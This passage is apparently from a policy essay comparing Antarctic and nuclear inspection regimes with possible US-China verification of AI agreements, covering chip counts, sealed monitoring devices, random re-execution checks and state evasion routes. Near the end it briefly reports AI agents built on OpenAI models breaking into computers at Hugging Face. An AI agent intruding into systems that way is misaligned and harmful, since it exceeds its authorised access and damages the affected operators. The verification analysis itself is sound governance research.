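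No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on Douma, Syria, an American-led coalition bombed targets in the country. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. In the war in Ukraine, the OPCW, which runs the convention, has used a milder procedure, the technical assistance visit. Its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) covers samples that Ukraine said it had collected after an incident near Mariivka. After one such visit, the OPCW confirmed that riot-control gas had been present but did not name a culprit. Its staff said that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from", according to the Arms Control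 Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

Ukraine could request these visits to its own side of the front without anyone else's consent. A challenge inspection inside Russia would amount to a public accusation, and an accuser whose inspectors found nothing would look foolish. Governments may therefore be reluctant to use a right they fought to obtain. An unused right places little burden on the inspected state, so the convention is weaker evidence than the INF Treaty that states will accept intrusive inspection at home.

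### The cases side by side

| Agreement | What was at stake | Were weapons already there? | Whose ground | Inspection that governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Little in the short term | No | Neither superpower's; seven states claimed parts | Anywhere, at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967: Moon | Prestige, little military use | No | Nobody's | Reciprocal visits after notice and consultation |
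| Outer Space Treaty, 1967: orbit | A great deal | Military satellites, but no nuclear weapons | Nobody's | None |
| Tlatelolco, 1967 | Future nuclear weapons in the region | No | The parties' own | IAEA safeguards on nuclear material |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Tracking submarines | Listening systems, but no nuclear weapons | Beyond 12 miles from the coast; some claims | Observation; inspection only by agreement |
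| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Warning of a surprise attack | Yes | The parties' own | Up to three visits a year per state, with sensitive places exempt |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles that threatened Europe and the Soviet Union | Yes | The parties' own and their allies' | Hundreds of visits to listed sites, and resident teams |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Existing stockpiles | Yes | The parties' own | Any place at 12 hours' notice, with a right to protect secrets |

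The table includes only agreements that governments reached. The total test ban and the Arctic inspection zone failed, and inspection on home territory was an obstacle to both. Including them would make home territory look like a more serious barrier.

Even so, one success, the INF Treaty, is enough to show that the Antarctic conditions are not necessary for inspection. It involved high stakes, deployed missiles and home territory, yet it had more inspections in its first year than Antarctica has had in its whole history. Antarctica and the Moon show that the conditions can be enough for at least some inspection. But the Moon met all of them and its inspectors were not given free access, so the conditions did not determine how free inspectors would be.

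How much inspection would expose is a better predictor of the terms in later treaties. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty has no exemptions, and governments could keep their secrets out of Antarctica. Every later agreement that let inspectors onto home territory limited what they could see, by listing sites, exempting places or letting the host cover things up. The seabed and Earth orbit were new environments outside anyone's territory, like Antarctica, but the superpowers had equipment in both that they did not want others to examine. An offer of reciprocal inspection on the seabed failed because one superpower had more to hide than the other.

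## How AI in 2026 compares with Antarctica in 1959

American officials in the late 1950s saw little at stake in Antarctica in the near future. Neither Washington nor Beijing treats AI so casually.

### What the two governments say is at stake

On 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, spoke of working with China to reduce the risks of AI while competing for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

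American trade policy is better evidence than the speeches, because it costs chipmakers sales. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If he meant it, he thinks a hardware lead of that length is worth the lost business. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the disputes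 that continued after the meeting.

The two governments also see a shared danger. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's word for AI.) Bessent expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Shenzhen he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account is less specific, saying that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

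The stakes of the AI race may be lower than governments think. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the rivalry over AI that could match people at most cognitive work. In it, James Fearon argues that even such a system would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test the attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the country that loses the race can still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. Leaders in both capitals act as if a great deal is at stake.

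### How large the lead is

In 1959 no country led in Antarctic weapons, so a ban could not lock any country into second place. Governments worried about their relative position only on territory, and Article IV left every territorial claim unchanged. No clause could set aside the question of relative position in AI, where a freeze would benefit the leader more than the follower.

Sources disagree about how far the United States is ahead of China. In a chapter of the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe see a trend towards rough parity despite American export controls. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed well with Western ones on important benchmarks. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, says China knows that it is behind in foundation models (the large general models that other products are built on) and in the hardware that runs them. Both could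 be right, since a country can come close on benchmarks while still short of chips.

NIPP concludes that China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up, which assumes that China would cheat. If both sides stopped, the United States would keep its lead, so China would have the stronger reason to refuse.

The size of the lead also affects whether either side wants inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a government expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rival about what it is building. Vaynman and Volpe assume that any lead will be short and its extent uncertain, which makes mutual restraint more attractive.

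### Programmes that already exist

Antarctica had no weapons programmes in 1959, but in AI the programmes already exist. Companies sell AI models to the public and train them in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Daley notes that a single cluster of these chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Vaynman and Volpe write that autonomous attack drones are already barely distinguishable from peaceful ones, and that the algorithms that manage supply chains can also coordinate drone swarms.

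An agreement to scrap existing systems would therefore resemble the INF Treaty, which took missiles away from armies that had them. An agreement about future systems looks more like the Antarctic ban, because it would forbid something nobody has built yet. The likeness is limited, though, because no American agency had asked for nuclear explosions in Antarctica, whereas companies and governments are already funding more capable AI and competing hard to build it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer. Vaynman and Volpe put human-level AI in the early to mid-2030s.

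Ownership also differs. Governments ran the Antarctic stations, so a government that accepted observers was opening its own facilities. In AI, as Daley observes, states would make the promise, but laboratories, cloud companies and chipmakers would carry much of it out, and each has its own secrets.

### Where the machines stand

Most of the large American and Chinese data centres are in their home countries, where an inspection would be as delicate as one inside Russia in 1963. Others are in third countries, including the five named in the American chip rule.

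These overseas sites are a poor substitute for Antarctica. Malaysia and Brazil are sovereign states and would have to consent. More importantly, a company's secrets go wherever it does its computing, so a company that trains a model in Johor has the model there, whereas an Antarctic expedition could leave its secrets at home. The chip rule also gives little weight to location. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, so Washington can treat two buildings on the same street differently depending on who controls the chips inside.

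American inspectors could examine a Chinese company's work in Malaysia without entering China, which might spare Beijing some embarrassment. But they would learn as much as they would from inspecting the same work in China, and inspecting the seabed raised the same difficulty.

### What a visitor could learn

Someone walking through a data centre would see rows of similar cabinets and learn almost nothing about what the computers inside were doing. According to Daley, a monitor trying to find out might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the training job consists of. The table shows what such access could reveal.

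| What an inspector might see | What a rival could do with it | Nearest thing at an Antarctic station |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model without having trained it | None |
| Training methods and data | Build a similar model sooner | Unpublished scientific results |
| Customers' data | Read the business of companies and government agencies | Official papers on a supply ship |
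| Numbers of chips, connections and breakdowns | Judge how fast the country could expand, and where sabotage would hurt | Fuel stores and landing strips |

Daley warns that even routine summary reports could, over time, reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and data on power use. The rival could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

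Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments also tolerated inspectors close to sensitive information. This is a good argument that states could accept disclosing the locations of their data centres. The argument is weaker for disclosing what is inside them, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector does not gain a missile by learning where its base is. Baker's hope also depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing the work on them.

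Commercial secrecy has been an obstacle to verification before. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of those negotiations.

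### Two questions about any technology

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet governments have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain part of the difference with two questions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical features, how far the two kinds of development follow the same path, how each is deployed, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship's guns and armour identify it as military, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

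The other question is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on the cost of each additional one. Integration determines how much damage an inspection does by revealing unrelated information. Nuclear plants are isolated from other activities, so a visitor learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry, but a visitor to a drone factory may learn about weapons and commercial products that the agreement does not cover.

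Combining the answers gives four groups. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies into these groups. Some technologies moved from one group to another, so there are 29 episodes in all. The counts below come from their classification.

| Civilian and military uses | Breadth of use | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | How states monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Satellites and other intelligence, later some inspections |
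| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Intrusive inspection of nuclear and chemical plants |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries | Intelligence, or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | No verification |

They call the last group the "dead zone" because inspectors would have to see a great deal, and seeing it would do great damage. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention.

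Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can become hard to restrain. Early satellites had a few specialised uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific one from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much. Worsening relations could also explain the failure to agree on a ban, although in June 1979 the same governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which by then were easy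 to recognise.

The evidence has weaknesses. One of the five dead-zone cases is motor vehicles, which hardly anyone wanted to ban. Vaynman and Volpe also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores (military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, narrow military use, wide civilian use) but put chemicals in the second group and biotechnology in the fourth. The Chemical Weapons Convention has real inspections, which suggests that wide civilian use does not rule out inspection as long as the military use is narrow.

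### Where AI falls

A trained model is a file, and one that answers customers' questions looks much like one that helps to plan an attack. Any sign of its purpose would be buried in the software, so inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. Development paths also overlap, since a company can train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. Converting a model to a new use by copying it and giving it new instructions takes far less time than turning a reactor programme into a bomb.

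Military AI could become easier to tell from civilian AI once it is deployed. Missiles became easier to tell from space rockets around 1970, partly because armies put them into silos. Vaynman and Volpe suggest in their 2025 chapter that governments could require military AI to use distinct hardware or safety protocols.

The answer is clearer for breadth of use. General models can be used in almost every kind of office work and many kinds of weapon, and once a company has paid to train one, each further use costs little. Unlike chemicals, AI is on its way to wide use in armed forces as well as in business. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place it in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail even after governments better understand what it can do.

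That verdict goes further than their evidence supports. Their list excludes technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, and those that are only components, such as microprocessors. A later chapter describes AI as this kind of enabling technology. They argue that including enabling technologies would have strengthened their result, because no agreement limits them, but concede that governments had little reason to seek such an agreement.

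The difficulty of inspection also depends on what an agreement forbids. Daley places the large clusters used for training somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard they are to hide, because they need so many chips and so much power and cooling. If governments limited the size of training runs whatever their purpose, inspectors would not have to tell military work from civilian work. Article V similarly banned all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, so observers did not have to judge whether one was peaceful. AI inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden run from permitted work on the same chips, and the limit would not reduce the harm that inspection itself could cause.

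Antarctica does not fit neatly into the four groups either. A missile base on the ice would have been easy to recognise, but armed forces use ships and aircraft everywhere, so the theory would predict restricted inspections. Article VII has no such restrictions, likely because Antarctica was isolated from the countries' other forces. An observer at McMurdo saw a few transport planes and learned little about the rest of the American air force.

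### A ban on a system nobody has built

Suppose two governments agree never to carry out a training run ten times larger than any so far. On the day they sign, nobody is breaking the rule, as in Antarctica in 1959. But a forbidden base in Antarctica would have had to be built on empty ground, where any large construction was suspicious, while the forbidden run could take place in data centres already used for customers' work, military projects and smaller training runs. To show that it is not carrying out such a run, a government would have to account for what its chips are doing.

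In Antarctica both the forbidden activity and the inspected places were empty of anything worth hiding. With AI only the first would be true.

Nuclear power is a closer precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let inspectors into working plants to show that they were not making any. An American official wrote in 1967 that it was usually impossible to know what went on in such plants without inspecting them. West German officials worried that Moscow would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no fear for the rest of their defences and saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that they had no bomb. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear technology. By contrast, an inspector who learned how a frontier AI laboratory works might also learn about its commercial products, its government's intelligence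 tools and its next model.

The Antarctic Treaty banned military measures across the whole continent, so it also kept most military secrets out of the places observers could visit. A ban on one future AI model would not do the same for data centres, even if it were signed early. Companies and armed forces would keep moving work into them, and inspectors looking for the same forbidden training run would have more secrets around them each year.

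## Which AI restraint agreements could accept intrusive inspection

An inspector counting chips needs to see much less than one checking what a company is training on them. Governments might therefore accept one kind of AI agreement and refuse another, even if both would let foreign inspectors into the same building. People who write about AI treaties disagree about which kinds governments might accept. Some expect governments to admit inspectors only where little is at stake, while others want an agreement before the dangerous systems exist. A third group thinks governments could open even their most valuable AI work to inspection if inspectors learned less from it.

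### Inspectors only where little is at stake

The September 2026 summit between the United States and China produced a dialogue on AI and a planned channel for reporting incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. He was not talking about inspection, but if he is right, the relationship could not accommodate foreign inspectors in laboratories, which would be far more intrusive.

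US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American AI laboratories have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A government that believes this would expect restraining its laboratories to reduce its security as well as their sales.

Studies of earlier treaties suggest the opposite, that low stakes make inspection harder to get. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil and colleagues expect states to allow transparency roughly in proportion to the risks they perceive. Baker similarly thought in 2023 that states were probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was still a fairly low priority, and that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

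Optimists and pessimists about AI inspection have different stakes in mind. A government that hopes for more from AI loses more by holding back, while one that fears AI more gains more when its rival holds back. The superpowers accepted hundreds of inspections under the INF Treaty because each wanted the other's missiles gone. The pessimists are right that governments will refuse intrusive inspection of AI as long as they want their own systems more than they fear their rivals'.

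Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a shock could change that, such as a terrorist attack using AI, a near-miss crisis or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat. They point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led even rival governments to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The Cuban example is less encouraging for inspection than for cooperation in general, because the test ban treaty that followed the next summer had no inspectors.

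### An agreement before the capability exists

A ban on artificial superintelligence would share an advantage of the Antarctic Treaty. Nobody has built such a system, so any example that inspectors found would be a violation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pass such a ban and "pause advanced AI development with urgency", and she says this cannot wait until 2027. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Neither was writing about inspectors.

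Baker gives a different reason for starting early, which concerns the inspection system more than the ban. He recommends that governments first build a limited system, with legal powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. His evidence is that every strong system for checking nuclear agreements followed a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the long-range ones that mattered more to them.

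Baker reports that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on plants that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Other governments discovered each secret programme, or the state running it gave it up, before it produced a weapon. Governments might have less time to recover from a missed AI violation, because a state that finishes training a forbidden model can copy it to any number of places within hours.

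A limited inspection system is also of little use as a check unless it catches violations. If governments set one up early and it covers only a few willing companies, it will produce clean reports for years, and the Antarctic record shows how little a clean report proves. Its value would be in giving inspectors experience and governments practice in admitting them.

### Inspectors who learn less

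Baker and colleagues are most optimistic about agreements on things governments value highly. They conclude that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI work through six largely independent methods, while keeping models, data and code secret. They define large-scale work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Smaller projects would fall outside the system, so most companies and universities would not be inspected.

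Sealed monitoring devices could meet the simple condition for a deal. In the invented example of a ban on nuclear tests, monitoring had to have at least a 0.6 chance of exposing a violation and cost each side less than 20. Free access detected nearly everything but cost 40, so it failed. Suppose that sealed devices had a 0.7 chance of exposing a violation and cost 15. The deal would then work, even though the rivalry and the temptation to cheat were unchanged. It would fail again if the devices protected secrets so well that the chance dropped to 0.5. The proposal therefore depends on whether engineers can design a check that hides the model from inspectors without also hiding a violation.

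### Confirming what chips did without seeing the model

Inspectors must confirm that the chips did the work the company declared and that the company declared every large piece of work. The procedure below combines several options that Baker and colleagues describe and adds some standard cryptography.

1. The company declares each large job. It states when the job ran and on which chips, and it supplies digital fingerprints of the code, the data and the model at each stage. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can check that it matches, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file.
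2. Sealed devices, which both governments have examined, record the traffic between chips, the power they draw, or both. The records stay in the building.
3. Once the company has handed over its fingerprints and can no longer change them, the inspectors pick some stages of the job at random.
4. For each stage they pick, the company loads the real code, data and model onto a small separate cluster of chips that both sides guard. This cluster repeats the work and compares its result with the fingerprint.
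5. The cluster tells the inspectors only whether the two match. It can also run whatever test the agreement calls for, such as measuring a model's skill at a forbidden task, and report only a pass or a fail.
6. The inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with the total that the power records imply. If the declared work is too small, the chips did something else as well.

The inspectors never see the model. They learn that a declaration was true and that the model passed a test.

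Random checks can be efficient. If a company has falsified a share f of its stages and inspectors repeat k of them, the chance of finding at least one false stage is about

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 5 per cent of the stages are false, inspectors who repeat 50 stages have a 92 per cent chance of catching the company. If 1 per cent are false, repeating 50 gives only about a 39 per cent chance, and inspectors need to repeat about 300 to reach 95 per cent. That is still a small part of the original work, which has many thousands of stages.

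Adding up the total computation is harder, because a small error in the records of a very large data centre can hide a whole training run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its power records are accurate to within 5 per cent. A government could then keep 5,000 chips on secret work within that margin of error. Assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 5,000 chips would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

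### The 1961 rule on papers

Owen's proposal for American supply ships in Antarctica was likewise meant to let an inspector answer one question without the host revealing anything else. An observer could confirm that a secret document was paper but could not read it.

The rule worked for paper because the banned items, such as missile bases, were not documents. But a forbidden AI model is a file, so it may be inside the data a company wants to keep secret. Looking at the file would not help an inspector. The check has to use the file's contents in a calculation and release only the result, so it needs its own guarded computers.

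Inspecting a data centre also requires more trust than inspecting an Antarctic station. The Antarctic observer relied on his own eyes, and the Navy relied on a sailor to keep him away from the filing cabinet. In a data centre, the inspecting government must trust that the host has not tampered with the inspection device, and the host must trust that the device is not secretly sending out its model. Each would want to examine the device down to its circuits. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design among the unsolved problems.

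The Navy also protected itself by cutting the number of classified papers on its ships to an essential minimum. Companies could partly copy this by moving customers' data and government contracts to smaller clusters outside the inspection system. They could not move the frontier training run itself, because the inspectors would be there to check it.

### How ready the methods are

Most of the equipment does not exist in the form a treaty would need. The table describes the six methods, which Baker and colleagues call layers because several could be used at the same time.

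| Method | What it would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Keep a protected log of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but older chips may need replacing and governments may distrust the maker |
| Devices that tap the network between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
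| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Needs guarded clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and better estimates of normal power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Find inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
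| National intelligence | Gather evidence without permission | Other countries may not be able to confirm the findings |

According to the report, the three technical methods could probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress. One unsolved problem is that a company could write its code and data so that a partial repeat of the work looks innocent. Another is that AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and a company might hide cheating within that tolerance. The report describes a plausible way to address every difficulty it identifies, but most of these are designs that nobody has tested against a determined opponent. The report is also a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed.

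The methods that rely on people could start much sooner. They are closer to what observers did in Antarctica, although interviews would go further than Article VII, which does not mention questioning staff. There is some evidence that these methods work. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed it.

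The domestic precedent is of limited help because it depends on a government that is on the whistleblower's side. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case about misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers later received $83 million under an American programme that pays and protects people who report financial fraud. An engineer who reports her own country's secret training run is acting against her government, and Wasil and colleagues note that it might stop her from contacting anyone. They suggest regular interviews in person, so that she would not have to initiate contact.

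Inspectors visiting a data centre could judge its size and look at its hardware, but Wasil and colleagues think they could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. A right of access as broad as Article VII's would therefore be of limited use until chips keep such logs.

Using several methods at once should help. If three methods each had an independent 0.6 chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 94 per cent. But their independence is doubtful when a site is hidden. A device attached to known chips cannot detect an undeclared cluster, so several methods may fail together.

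States would have to look for hidden sites mainly through national technical means and other intelligence. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring satellite images, heat, power use, customs records and large payments for chips, but they also describe a way to evade each method. A government could build underground, pump the waste heat into a lake or the sea, put the data centre inside a power station, buy through shell companies, or make its own chips. China is already making its own chips, for reasons unrelated to hiding them.

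### Five agreements compared

The grades below are judgements based on the facts about AI programmes and the state of inspection methods at the end of 2026. Someone who expects sealed devices to work soon would raise several grades.

| Agreement | Cost of restraint | Cost of exposure | Place | Ease of detection | Intrusive inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems beyond a stated capability | Medium, and rising as companies get closer | High now, medium with sealed devices | Mostly home territory | Medium | Possible if the devices work |
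| Pause at the present frontier | Very high | High, and lasting | Mostly home territory | Low to medium | Unlikely |
| Ban on AI control of nuclear launch | Low | Extreme | The most secret sites at home | Very low | No |
| Rules for shared or third-country data centres | Low to medium | Low if shared, medium to high if commercial | A third country or a joint site | High inside, none elsewhere | Possible soonest |
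| Declared chip counts with sealed devices | Low | Low for counts, medium for devices | Home territory | High for declared chips, low for hidden ones | Counts first, devices later |

**A ban on systems beyond a stated capability** would not require anyone to dismantle anything, although companies are already spending heavily to reach such systems. In Baker's example, a company would have to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an agreed test. To check this, someone would have to run the test on the model, which is the hardest kind of access to grant. The company would also find out that it had crossed the line only after training had produced the capability.

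Governments could limit the number of operations in a training run instead, which inspectors could check more easily. But Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model was trained within the limit doesn't prove that it is safe. As methods improve, companies can reach the same capability with less computation, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would require another negotiation, and by then more companies would have something to lose.

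A high limit does make cheating easier to catch. If the parties set it at ten times the 2024 level, the 5,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would need about 19 months to exceed it, which gives inspectors and spies that long to notice.

**A pause at the present frontier** would need the most precise checking of the five agreements, because it leaves no margin between what developers can already do and what the agreement forbids. The same 5,000 chips could complete a run at the 2024 level in about two months. The pause would also require the parties to give up the most, since the United States would stop building the lead that Bessent calls its best defence and China would have to accept second place.

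A pause would also make exposure more damaging. A stolen model normally loses its value within a year or so, as better ones replace it. Under a pause, nothing may replace it, so the thief could have one of the best models in the world for as long as the agreement lasts. Laboratories would therefore want tighter security just when they were supposed to admit inspectors.

**A ban on AI control of nuclear launch.** In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China. Neither country gives up much by agreeing to this, since few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

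No government would let a rival check whether humans control its launch decisions. Inspectors would have to examine the computers, procedures and communications through which a president orders a launch, and an enemy who understood these could try to block the order. Even with that access, inspectors would find it hard to tell whether humans were making the decisions, because an officer who must approve every launch might still approve whatever the computer recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands.

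This is the clearest case in which governments would not admit inspectors even though little is at stake. They would lose almost nothing by restraint, as in Antarctica, but the sites are among the most secret that either country has. A promise without inspection is probably all that anyone can get, and it may still be worth having because each government has its own reasons to keep it.

**Rules for shared or third-country data centres.** A jointly run data centre is the AI arrangement most like an Antarctic station, because each government could decide what to bring and leave its secrets at home. Wasil and colleagues mention an ambitious version, in which governments would assign the most advanced development to a joint international project and outlaw it elsewhere. A modest version could host safety tests or joint research. Observers could go everywhere in it, but they would learn almost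 nothing about frontier training runs, which would continue at home.

Commercial data centres in third countries matter more and are harder to open to inspectors. The American chip rule of 16 November is meant to keep Chinese companies out of them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Baker and colleagues propose verifying how buyers use exported chips. If sellers could do this, Washington could replace bans on whole countries with checks on particular users, and American companies could sell more.

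The United States already does something similar with weapons. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the State Department checks foreign buyers of American defence equipment before it issues a licence and after delivery. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia might accept a sealed device as a condition of access, but it might suspect that a device approved by the US government would pass its work to American competitors. The Chinese government's interest in the bargain may also be fading, since Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the American chips they are still allowed to buy.

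President Trump's plans would shrink the territory available for inspection. On 20 November he said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, more of the world's advanced computing will be in the United States, where foreign inspectors are least welcome.

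An agreement to declare and monitor chips would forbid nothing at first. Each government would report how many advanced chips it has and where, inspectors would check the figures, and sealed devices on the chips would record how much the owners used them. Only the devices' records would expose much information. Baker estimates that the direct expense and disruption of inspections would be lower than or roughly similar to what states already accept for nuclear plants, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development.

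Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories, so that inspectors could compare the number of chips that left each factory with the number that data centres declared. Advanced chips come from few factories, so this might work better than searching for hidden data centres. But China would have to open its own chip industry to inspectors, and it is building that industry partly to escape American control. Chinese officials might see a foreign count of the industry's output as intelligence gathering for the next round of export controls.

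Baker and colleagues recommend caution about any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, for instance by switching chips off, and they suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. A government will ask whether a verification device without this function could acquire it later. If the answer is uncertain, the government would be accepting a possible means of sabotage in every large data centre it owns, a risk that has no counterpart in the Antarctic case.

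Even so, this agreement best fits Baker's advice to begin with a limited system. Governments could start by declaring chips, add visits to confirm the numbers, and install devices only after both sides had tried to defeat them. They would already have a working system when they negotiated a ban that needed one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society reports that this channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, so the governments had to create a new one in September 2026.

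ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. Both describe plans to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence".

The incident channel resembles the paragraph of Article VII that requires parties to send notices, but it has no observers to check them. The two governments have not said what they would report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models did at the AI platform Hugging Face. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident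 must be to be reported through the channel. He also expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, even though it involves no site visits.

Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but according to VOA, no written statement from the Shenzhen talks of 19 November included it. The understanding may be real, but the public has only one side's account of it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided which military operations are major enough to be covered.

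Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would begin. At the summit that week he had repeated his opposition to any "globalist" regulation of the technology. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position. Inspection by each government's own nationals, as in Antarctica, might be easier to defend, though he has not proposed it.

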